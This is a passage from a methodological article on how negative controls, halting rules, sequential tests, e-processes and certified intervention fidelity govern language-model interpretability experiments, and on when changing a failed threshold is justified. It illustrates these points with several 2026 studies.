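| 22.6 million parameters | 4.47, 5.99, 7.02 | 0.21, 0.14 | Proceed |
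| 125 million parameters | 6.09, 7.75, 5.62 | 1.09, 2.38 | Suspend the claim |

Xun then looked for the cause. A network with random weights scored −0.23, and five runs with shuffled labels scored between −1.72 and 1.36, so the analysis no longer seemed to leak. The failed control still scored between 2.34 and 2.42 with new permutations, and a newly trained model of the same kind scored 3.89. That control's slots have a built-in block structure, and in the larger model it apparently specialised a little without labels.

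Because the control now had a legitimate reason to score above zero, Xun used it as a baseline instead of a check. The new test subtracts the control's score from the labelled model's under the same permutations, and the difference must reach 3 standard deviations in all six comparisons. On the existing data, the weakest comparison reached only 2.68, so the test failed. The protocol allowed one larger replication, with newly trained models and 1,280 queries instead of 320. All six comparisons passed in the replication, with values from 5.02 to 7.87.

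The replication is the stronger evidence, because Xun devised the paired test after seeing the first set of results. The replication also included a third block-structured control that didn't count towards the verdict, and a labelled model reached only 2.21 against that control.

With two independent controls, a limit of two standard deviations stops about 9 per cent of sound experiments. The limit also gets stricter as the data grow, because four times as many queries halve the random spread and double the z-score of the same small effect. In the replication, the two controls in the main comparison scored 7.58 and 10.88, far above the original limit. Part of that rise was real, since one of them specialised about two and a half times as much as the earlier model of its kind. But both still specialised less than half as much as the average labelled model.

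The symbolic study mentioned earlier, *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, stopped for a different reason. It was designed to test whether a model represents an operation such as "next" or "previous" in a form that transfers between the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The causal test takes the difference between the activations for two operations in one domain and adds it to an activation in another domain.

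That test makes sense only if the model can do the tasks. In the preliminary screen, Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact required answer to 61 per cent of 720 questions, and only 11 of 36 task cells passed. The halt before the causal stage is not evidence against transfer, because an intervention has no clear target when the model's answers are unreliable.

The next stage used a new, fixed design with 36 candidates, each combining a prompt wording, two domains and a change of operation. A candidate could enter the causal test only if the model answered at least 14 of 16 questions exactly in each of four tasks. On the first dataset, twelve candidates qualified and five passed the causal test. The second dataset stayed closed until those results and the layers were fixed. On that dataset, six candidates qualified and three passed, but only one candidate passed on both datasets.

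For that candidate, the added difference moved the model an average of 55 per cent of the way to the expected answer. A difference taken from the wrong operation moved it about 29 per cent of the way, so roughly half the effect wasn't specific to the operation. Another set of controls replaced activations with themselves or added zero, which should change nothing, and all 1,344 measured effects were exactly zero. The study's frozen plan is in a private record, so outsiders can't confirm when it was frozen.

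### What a halt does to the main test

The 30 candidates that didn't qualify on the second dataset stayed in the correction for multiple testing, each with a p-value of 1. If the study had corrected only for the six candidates it measured, five of them would have had adjusted p-values below 0.05 instead of three.

A control-based halt raises a similar question about a single test. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the main test gives a false positive when there is no effect. Among the experiments that pass the control, the rate is

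$$P(\text{false positive} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{false positive and pass})}{P(\text{pass})} \le \frac{\alpha}{P(\text{pass})}$$

If the control's result is independent of the main test's, the error rate stays at exactly $\alpha$. Even if the two are related, a control that stops only 5 per cent of sound experiments can't raise a 5 per cent error rate above 5.3 per cent. But the original 55 per cent rule lets through only about 1.4 per cent of sound experiments, and if the two results are related, most of those could be false positives.

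The researchers can use the same 200 held-out statements for the shuffled-label control and the main permutation test. If the true labels are unrelated to the activations, the permutation test has the correct false-positive rate for any set of activations. The control's shuffles are separate random draws, so halting based on their results does not favour the true labels.

Using the same shuffled runs to decide whether to halt and to calculate the p-value makes false positives more likely. The experiments that pass the halting check have unusually low shuffled scores, which makes the real score look better than it is. With 19 shuffled runs and a limit that stops half of all sound experiments, the real result ranks first in 8.4 per cent of the remaining experiments when there is no effect, compared with 5 per cent without the halt. Drawing new shuffles for the p-value solves the problem.

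New shuffles don't help with controls that use the real labels. For example, a classifier that uses only the length of a statement might have a true accuracy of 55 per cent. If researchers proceed only when it scores 55 per cent or less on the held-out statements, its average score in the experiments that go ahead is about 52 per cent. A probe that is no better than this classifier can then seem to beat it by nearly 3 points (less if both get the same statements right). Researchers can avoid this by running the control on one set of statements and comparing the probe with the classifier on another.

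### Why repeated checks raise the error rate

Each control so far has been checked once, but researchers who watch results arrive may check many times, and each check is another opportunity to cross the limit by chance. If there is no effect and they apply a two-sided 5 per cent test after each fifth of the data, the probability of at least one significant result is about 14 per cent. This is lower than the 23 per cent for five independent checks ($1 - 0.95^5$) because each check includes the data from those before it. Ten checks raise the probability to about 19 per cent, and with unlimited data and checks a significant result is eventually certain.

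In the main test, these extra crossings are false positives, and in a control they are false halts.

According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, Abraham Wald described a solution in 1945, and manufacturers used his sequential test for quality control during the Second World War. Medical statisticians later developed group-sequential designs, which set a stricter limit for each planned look $k$ of $K$. With $Z_k$ for the test statistic at that look, the limits $c_k$ satisfy

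$$P\big(|Z_k| \ge c_k \text{ for some } k \le K\big) = \alpha$$

Many sets of limits do so. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares the three best-known ones for five equally spaced looks. These are the p-values they require:

| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
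| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

The O'Brien–Fleming limits follow $c_k = 2.04\sqrt{5/k}$. They make early stopping very difficult and leave the final test almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one. Pocock's limits are better at catching a large fault early but cost more sensitivity at the end. (Peto's are approximate, since the early looks add slightly to the 5 per cent used at the last one.)

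These designs fix the number of looks and their timing. Error spending is more flexible. The researchers choose a function $\alpha^*(t)$ for how much of the error they may have used once they have a fraction $t$ of the planned data, then set each limit so that the probability of having stopped by then equals $\alpha^*(t)$. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two functions that Lan and DeMets proposed to approximate Pocock's limits and O'Brien and Fleming's:

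$$\alpha^*(t) = \alpha \ln\big(1 + (e-1)t\big) \qquad\quad \alpha^*(t) = 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5 per cent test. At 40 per cent of the data, the first function has used 2.6 of the 5 percentage points and the second only 0.2. Researchers can choose when to look during the experiment, provided the choice doesn't depend on the results. If they add a look because the last one was nearly significant, the false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within 5 per cent.

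A stopping rule for futility can use the same kind of function to distribute the probability of missing a real effect across interim analyses, as *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* explains. Stopping for futility can't create false positives, but it ends some experiments that would have succeeded.

### Checking a control after every prediction

With an e-process, researchers can check as often as they like. It works like a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with one unit and bets on each result in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. In that case a large gain is unlikely, however long the game lasts and whenever the gambler stops. If $K_n$ is the capital after $n$ bets, Ville's inequality gives

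$$P\left(K_n \ge \frac{1}{\delta} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \delta$$

For a false-halt rate of at most 5 per cent, the researchers stop when the capital reaches 20.

Take one shuffled-label probe, at a layer chosen in advance. The researchers draw each statement's control label by tossing a coin, so a sound probe is right with probability 0.5 whatever happened before. Let $B_t$ be 1 if prediction $t$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. They bet a fixed amount that the probe will be right:

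$$K_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + 0.4\,(B_t - 0.5)\big)$$

Each correct prediction multiplies the capital by 1.2 and each wrong one by 0.8, so the average multiplier is 1 for a sound probe. The table follows two invented runs that start with the same 26 correct answers out of 40:

| Statements scored | Run A: correct | Run A: ordinary p-value | Run A: capital | Run B: correct | Run B: capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
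| 40 | 26 | 0.04 | 5.0 | 26 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 48 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 51 | 16.9 |
| 120 | 69 | 0.06 | 3.3 | 76 | 56.7 (halt) |
| 160 | 90 | 0.07 | 2.2 | – | – |
| 200 | 110 | 0.09 | 1.0 | – | – |

An ordinary test at the 5 per cent level would have stopped both runs at the first look. Under the e-process, run A continues and its advantage shrinks, while run B keeps scoring above 60 per cent and halts by the third look.

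Allowing checks at any time makes a leak harder to detect. If a leak raises the probe's true accuracy to 60 per cent, this rule detects it within 200 statements about three quarters of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a single test at the end. Detection also depends on the size of the bet. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 suit a probe that is right 60 per cent of the time, but at 55 per cent the capital has almost no tendency to grow. With multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9, the capital of a probe that is right 55 per cent of the time would take about 600 statements on average to reach 20.

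The method extends to all 60 probes. The researchers keep a separate capital for each probe and halt when the average reaches 20. An average of fair games is also fair, so the false-halt rate stays at or below 5 per cent however correlated the layers are. The researchers don't need to know that correlation, whereas the fixed limit depended on it and could only be placed somewhere between 58 and 61 per cent.

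If several wordings of a fact share a label, they have to count as one bet, with $B_t$ as the proportion the probe gets right. To show that the control is clean, the researchers need a second e-process that bets against an accuracy of 55 per cent or more, because low capital in the first doesn't show this. With a sound probe, winning that second bet would take about 600 statements on average.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, used e-processes to test 89 sparse autoencoder features at once, to find which ones GPT-2 small needs for the indirect-object task. Khera compared the output with and without each feature, and limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. Six features passed, and five of them already had published interpretations that fit the task. The threshold for passing rises with the number of candidates, so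 each of the six needed a capital of at least 297 ($89 / (6 \times 0.05)$). On artificial data with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers can also use betting to stop when they have enough evidence for a circuit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, which Amir Asiaee presented at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, applies this method to any intervention with a score between 0 and 1. The score might be whether a simplified network agrees with the original, or how much of the correct behaviour a patch restores.

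The first step is to state what the score averages over. If $X$ is a random input, $I$ a random intervention and $Y$ the score, the quantity to estimate is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(X, I)\big]$$

The answer depends on which interventions the researchers sample, so they have to declare that distribution in advance. They then run the interventions one at a time and update a confidence interval $C_n$ after each, with the guarantee

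$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1 - \delta$$

A 95 per cent confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size $n$, with at least a 95 per cent chance that all of these intervals contain the true value. Researchers can therefore stop as soon as the lower end of the current interval passes their target. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval doesn't allow this, because its guarantee holds only at one sample size fixed in advance.

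Asiaee builds the intervals in two ways. The simpler one divides the error $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes:

$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. After 2,000 interventions, the 95 per cent interval extends 0.070 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of interval at one fixed sample size. The other method runs the capital process above for every possible value $m$ of the average, with $m$ in place of 0.5, and adjusts the bets as it goes. The interval contains every $m$ for which the capital is still below $1/\delta$. When the scores vary little, this method excludes wrong values much faster.

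In one set of experiments, Asiaee removed or merged some of the 512 units in one layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Asiaee then swapped some of the remaining activations between two images and checked whether the original and reduced networks still gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the betting method needed only 64 tests to show that one version with 256 units agreed with the original at least 90 per cent of the time. The simpler interval needed 1,141. The betting method can't finish in fewer than 64 tests, since even a complete copy of the network took that many. When the chance of swapping was 50 per cent, no reduced network reached 90 per cent agreement, and the highest rate was 69 per cent.

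The other main experiment tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Patching them in restored 96 to 97 per cent of the correct behaviour on average. For every circuit, the betting method took 102 to 118 tests to establish that recovery was at least 90 per cent. Establishing at least 95 per cent took 357 tests for the largest circuit and 1,545 for one with seven heads.

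Asiaee tested whether the guarantee holds under repeated checking by running 500 simulations, checking the interval after every ten samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95 per cent betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6 per cent of runs, and the simpler intervals contained it in all of them.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. To keep the estimate on the declared distribution $\Pi$, they weight each score by $\Pi(I)/q(I)$, where $q(I)$ is the probability with which they chose intervention $I$. They must choose $q$ before seeing the score. In a comparison with five seeds, sampling guided by past failures took more tests than ordinary random sampling. The median was 118 tests rather than 88 to show that a poor reduction agreed less than 70 per cent of the time, and 3,800 rather than 1,217 to show that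 a good one agreed at least 90 per cent of the time.

The guarantee assumes independently drawn inputs, a bounded score and a single claim chosen in advance. Researchers who test $K$ circuits and report the best need to use $\delta/K$ for each. Asiaee bounds the recovery score by recording values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. A patch that overshoots therefore gets a perfect score of 1, and a useless patch with erratic effects can average above 0.

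Even when all these assumptions hold, the certificate applies only to the score. Asiaee also removed half of the layer's units at random. At the 10 per cent swap rate, the resulting network agreed with the original 95.4 per cent of the time, and the betting method certified agreement above 90 per cent after 249 tests. A reduced network with the same certificate may therefore be no better than a random one, so researchers have to compare the two directly. Asiaee did this for one pair, using the same inputs and swaps for both networks at the 50 per cent rate. A network with merged units agreed with the original 3.3 percentage points more often than the randomly reduced one. The betting interval for this difference was ±1.6 points, which excludes zero, while the simpler interval was ±6.7 points, which includes it.

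## Changing a threshold after a failed run

When a failed control stops an experiment, the researchers can look for the fault or, more quickly, change the halting rule. They might raise the limit a little, or rerun the control with new shuffles and hope for a lower score. Sometimes the rule was wrong, so it is hard to tell whether a change corrects the rule or just excuses the failure.

### What a looser limit lets through

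In this example, one shuffled-label probe, at a layer chosen in advance, is tested on 200 statements and passes if it gets no more than 110 (55 per cent) right. If a leak raises its expected accuracy on shuffled labels to 58 per cent, the probe will still sometimes pass by chance. The table shows how often this happens under four rules. The last column assumes that half of all experiments have this leak.

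| Rule | Sound control passes | Leaky control passes | Chance of a leak after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, one attempt | 93% | 22% | 19% |
| 55%, up to three attempts | Over 99.9% | 52% | 34% |
| 60%, one attempt | 99.8% | 74% | 43% |
| Just above whatever score appears | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Under the original rule, a pass cuts the chance of a leak from 50 to 19 per cent. With a limit of 60 per cent, a pass barely lowers it. If the researchers set the limit just above whatever score they observed, every experiment passes, so a pass is not evidence that the experiment is sound.

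Raising the limit from 55 to 60 per cent only when a run fails passes exactly the same experiments as a plain limit of 60, though researchers may feel that they are still using the 55 per cent rule. The higher limit passes additional experiments in which the control got 111 to 120 answers right. A leaky control scores in that range 52 per cent of the time and a sound one only 7 per cent, so about 89 per cent of these additional experiments have the leak.

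Retrying a run has the same effect. With fresh shuffles each time, the leaky control has a 91 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* therefore repeated only runs that had aborted or were invalid, never one that had produced a valid verdict. Li and Sreedhar had a similar rule for training runs. If a comparison had too few, they could add more only through a dated amendment made before anyone had read the new results.

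Repeating a control is useful if the final score includes every run. Three runs give 600 predictions, and a limit of about 53.5 per cent on the pooled score stops 5 per cent of sound experiments. This limit catches the leak about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for running the control up to three times and accepting the first pass.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. The 55 per cent rule is a moderately severe test of the claim that this control has no leak, but a limit set just above the observed score doesn't test that claim. Severity depends on what the researchers would have done with other results, so readers can't judge it without knowing when the researchers chose the limit.

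*Transparency Makes Research Evaluable* (Joe and Uri, 2022) describes the same problem in a pre-registered field experiment on crime. Police officers introduced themselves to residents of public housing, and the registered analysis, which counted crimes within 65 feet of the buildings over nine months, gave $p = 0.841$. The published paper disclosed this result but emphasised crimes within 250 feet during the first three months, where $p = 0.036$. Either choice would have been defensible in advance. But if researchers choose the analysis after seeing the results, the p-value understates how easily luck could have produced the result, because at least one of several analyses is more likely to succeed by luck than any single one.

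The crime paper also reported results for 81 combinations of distance and period. Sixteen were significant, but they were weaker evidence of robustness than they seemed, because the analyses shared most of their data. Joe and Uri shuffled the treatment labels 50,000 times. Among the shuffles where the main result was similarly significant by chance, 43 per cent also had at least 16 significant results out of the 81. The same objection applies when researchers defend a new limit by showing that the control also passes at neighbouring layers.

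### When the limit was wrong from the start

The case for changing a threshold is strongest when the original could never have worked. In the full truth experiment, the 55 per cent rule applies to the highest of 60 shuffled-label probes and stops up to 98.6 per cent of sound experiments, so a failure is hardly evidence of a fault. Keeping the rule only because it was registered would waste good work and encourage researchers to register very loose limits next time.

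Loosening a limit can improve it. The corrected limit, which is looser, is between 58 and 61 per cent, depending on how similar the layers are. With the right value for each case, the rule stops at most 5 per cent of sound experiments and still catches an 8-point leak in all the probes at least 96 per cent of the time.

But anyone whose control has failed can claim that the limit was wrong. A reasonable test is whether someone who had never seen the failed run could have shown the error from the design or from separate null data. The 60-probe calculation passes this test because it uses only the number of statements, the number of probes and the intended false-halt rate, so it gives the same answer whatever the control scored. Arguing that "the control only got 58 per cent, and that's close to 55" fails the test because it relies on the result.

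In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made an amendment that passes this test. They studied language models that keep querying a broken search tool, and wrote software that makes a model answer after it has judged five results in a row useless. As a control, they planned to replace the model's judgments with coin tosses. Any five tosses of a fair coin would all come up "useless" only one time in 32, so the control would rarely have made the model answer, and beating it would have meant little. Before the runs that the amendment applied to, they replaced the coin with a random signal that gave "useless" verdicts as often as each model did on development data.

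In the same study, a prediction failed because of a flawed measure. Zhang and colleagues measured whether models respond to accumulating evidence by comparing how often they stop after four or five failed searches with how often they stop after one or two. The researchers predicted a value near zero for one larger model, but the result was 0.32. A model that stops late also scores high on this measure. A simulated agent that stopped based only on elapsed time reached 0.5, which demonstrates the flaw without relying on the failed prediction.

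The researchers' new measure compares histories of the same length. They defined it after seeing earlier results, so they tested it again on 300 unused questions, and all nineteen registered tests passed. The original prediction is still listed as a failure.

Researchers usually look for errors in a threshold only after it has halted an experiment, so they tend to correct thresholds that are too strict and miss those that are too loose. They can reduce this bias by applying the same check to every threshold in the plan, including those the experiment passed.

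The design may also show that a limit is wrong without showing what should replace it. For example, the right limit might be 61 per cent if the layers are nearly independent, but 58 per cent if they are more correlated. Researchers whose highest control score was 60 per cent would then have a motive to argue that the layers are nearly independent, because the run passes only under the higher limit. Measuring the correlation on separate null data should settle this.

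In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had a clearly useless cut-off but no independent way to choose another. Abliteration removes the refusal direction from a model's weights, and Fafuła predicted that it would make models express low confidence less often. The plan defined low confidence as 0.45 or below, but at most 0.2 per cent of decisions were that low in each of the four models tested, so there was almost nothing to compare. Fafuła could have found this before any comparison by checking the unmodified models' confidence scores.

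Fafuła then tried a cut-off of 0.60, chosen after seeing all the data. In one model, Gemma, the share of low-confidence decisions rose from 16 to 30 per cent after abliteration, the opposite of the prediction. Fafuła reported both cut-offs, called the second exploratory and recorded the prediction as not confirmed.

### How to repair a failed threshold

A repair that keeps the control useful has five steps:

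1. Find out why the run failed, changing one thing at a time.
2. If the limit was at fault, set a new one on separate null data while the real results are still hidden.
3. Freeze the new limit, with its date, the reason for the change and what the researchers had already seen.
4. Run the control once more on fresh data.
5. Report the verdict under both the old limit and the new one.

The order of the first two steps matters because, if the leak is still in the pipeline, the new null runs will contain it too. For a single probe, their scores would centre on 58 per cent, and a limit at their 95th percentile would be about 64 per cent. Null runs with the leak would stay within that limit 95 per cent of the time, and the researchers could truthfully report that they had calibrated it on null data. They can detect the leak by checking the average null score, which should be about 50 per cent when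 labels are drawn by coin toss. Over 100 independent runs, that average varies by only about 0.35 points, so an 8-point shift would be obvious.

If the diagnosis finds a fault, the researchers should fix it and leave the limit unchanged. Fafuła had to fix a fault in a different part of the study. The files published with the abliterated Gemma model included an outdated template, which put stray brackets and line-break codes into the model's instructions. An audit found the problem by comparing the number of tokens in each request. Fafuła discarded the whole run and repeated it with the correct template.

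The plan allowed the second stage to go ahead only if the first stage found an effect, and the first stage had also used data from the faulty run. Fafuła checked this condition again on the clean data, and it was still met. Researchers who replace a faulty run need to recheck every decision that depended on it.

A record that only the researchers can edit is of little use for the third step. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) logs every change to its rules with a reason, and treats a gate as void after any unlogged change. In its second series, the researchers saved the rules 18 seconds before the run began, and the output file names the version the run used. The paper discloses that the file also recorded unsaved local changes for one part of the experiment.

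How much fresh data the researchers need depends on which results they have already seen. If they have not yet seen the real probe's results, new shuffles are enough, because they only need to repeat the control. If they have seen that the real probe scored 78 per cent, they know they could lose that result if the control fails again, and this may influence how they set the new limit. They then need new statements for both the main test and the control.

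If the researchers can't get fresh data, for instance because the dataset is small or the model is no longer available, the registered verdict is still "uninterpretable". They can report that the probe scored 78 per cent, and that the control failed its registered limit but would have passed one they now have reason to prefer. Readers can use this as a description or as a reason to run another experiment. The researchers can't say that the probe's result survived its negative control, because it failed the only control that could have led them to reject it.

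### Cases from 2026

Li and Sreedhar kept the strictest record. They registered 42 predictions about how language models lose grammatical rules, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. They never converted an unscoreable prediction into a pass or a failure. Their pass rate was 65 per cent of the 34 predictions they could score. Counting the other eight as passes would have raised it to 71 per cent of all 42.

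Li and Sreedhar were equally strict about near misses. One prediction failed by 0.008. They also predicted that models would keep using "an" before vowels when the training text contained about as much evidence against the rule as for it. At least two of three training runs had to reach an accuracy of 0.8, but the scores were 0.76, 0.69 and 0.55. They note that the point at which the rule broke down was still compatible with their earlier results, but they counted the prediction as failed under the original threshold.

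The researchers worded two predictions too vaguely to score as written. They had predicted that a validity check would fail and that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise", but they didn't define either outcome until they came to score the predictions. Before computing the verdicts, they decided that the check would count as failed if it failed in at least two of three training runs, and that a change of at most 0.05 would count as within noise.

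Li and Sreedhar could also have blamed a failure on timing. Adding evidence for a lost rule to the training text had not restored the rule, but about a third of that evidence arrived after the rule had collapsed. Before starting any runs of a new test, they wrote a dated amendment that named an outcome for every possible result. In the new test, all the evidence came before the collapse. None of the three models recovered, so the original failure stood, and the timing objection became much weaker.

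A study can also record a missed tolerance and continue. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* checked whether two ways of computing a model's scores agreed to within 0.0001. On one set of 100 questions, the largest difference was 0.000117. The study left the tolerance unchanged and recorded the failure, although raising it to 0.0002 would probably have been harmless.

The study then tested whether the difference came from rounding or from a programming error. It set a limit of $10^{-9}$ and repeated the calculation at higher precision on the ten questions with the largest differences. Extra precision should not have removed a difference caused by a programming error, but the largest difference fell to $1.67 \times 10^{-13}$. A reviewer accepted the exception and let the study continue. The exception was also low-risk because those questions were not used in the main comparison.

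This study also shows why it is useful to report the results under both the old and new rules. After the halt described earlier, it retested one of its candidate methods under a new selection rule. The method saved 5.3 percentage points more computation than its competitor under the new rule and 2.2 points less under the old one, averaged over three benchmarks with 4,750 sealed questions in total. There was a good argument for the new rule, since five of the six settings chosen by the old one lost more accuracy than the study allowed. But a reader who saw only the first number would not have known that the rule determined which method saved more.

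Waiving a stopping rule can make it impossible to compare results under the original and changed rules. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran four pre-registered studies of automated searches for better prompts and settings. During the third, they changed the rules for when a search stops or restarts. The original code would have stopped some of those searches, and nobody knows which settings it would have selected. Xu and Chen disclose this, but they can't report the verdict under the original rule because they didn't run that experiment.

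In the fourth study's pilot, a new way of scoring candidates had to change at least 1 per cent of the search's decisions. The pilot missed that threshold, but the main study went ahead and reported the figure only as a description. The figure in the main study was 1.34 per cent, which suggests that going ahead did little harm. However, the study would have continued even if the figure had been lower, so the threshold no longer served as a check.

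Xu and Chen were much stricter about a smaller lapse. They had promised to save a list of fingerprints of every request before a certain stage, but instead saved each fingerprint just before sending the request. They had disclosed this beforehand as a harmless change, but their plan said that any deviation would make every claim descriptive. After they had read the results, a review by Codex, an AI coding tool, classified the change as a deviation. They agreed and removed all the study's verdicts, including those for the five of twelve claims that had met their criteria, while all 8,426 numbers in the analysis stayed the same.

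The penalty looks out of proportion, since late fingerprints could hardly have affected the answers. A better plan would have specified in advance which deviations affect which claims. But deciding after the results were known that this deviation didn't count would have been the kind of choice the rule was meant to prevent.

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) describes a repair based on a sound diagnosis but with a fragile result. The study examined why a language model scores much higher on a set of puzzle games with one kind of supporting software than with another. One registered prediction was that at least half of the gap comes from showing the model its own earlier reasoning.

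Some runs ended early because the model used up its output allowance before it had written a summary of the game so far. Lencevicius raised the allowance from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens and replaced one of the affected runs. The cause is visible in the error itself, and the maintainers of the original software later removed the same cap for the same reason. But Lencevicius adopted the change after seeing how far the replaced run had got, and so reported the results both ways:

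| | Rules as frozen | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the disputed run | 71.43 | 18.06 |
| Share of the gap due to earlier reasoning | 35% | 57% |
| Prediction of at least half | Fails | Holds |

The larger allowance should have helped the model, yet the new run scored far lower. Chance is a likely explanation, because two runs of another configuration with the same settings scored 58.17 and 18.11. The amendment was justified as a software repair, but one replacement run is too little evidence for the prediction. Several runs under the new allowance would have been more informative than either column.

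All of these changes followed a failure, but a trivial result that passes can also show that a threshold is wrong. The blog post *The Penlight Tightens* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) describes a rule for accepting that a direction affects a model's behaviour. Ablating the direction had to change the model's compliance rate by more than six standard deviations of the changes caused by random directions. Two directions passed with changes of only a few thousandths, because the random directions had hardly any effect.

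The threshold of six standard deviations was less strict than it sounds, because the rule required only three random directions, and a standard deviation estimated from three values is very uncertain. If the effects follow a normal curve, a fourth random direction would be more than six estimated standard deviations from the average of the first three about 3.5 per cent of the time. If the estimate came from five directions, a further direction would be that far from their average about 0.5 per cent of the time.

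The new rule requires at least five random directions and a change of at least 0.02. Adding the tested direction must also have the opposite effect from removing it. When bigsnarfdude applied the new rule to the earlier results, the two directions with small effects failed, and a third, which had lowered compliance by 0.11, still passed. The 0.02 minimum was chosen with these results already known, but a minimum of 0.01 or 0.05 would have given the same verdicts.

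Tightening a rule is usually safer than loosening it because it removes claims, but it can still be biased. Researchers who dislike a result could make its control stricter until the control fails, and then call the experiment uninterpretable. A stricter limit therefore needs the same justification as a looser one, from the design or from separate data, and researchers should also apply it to the results they like.
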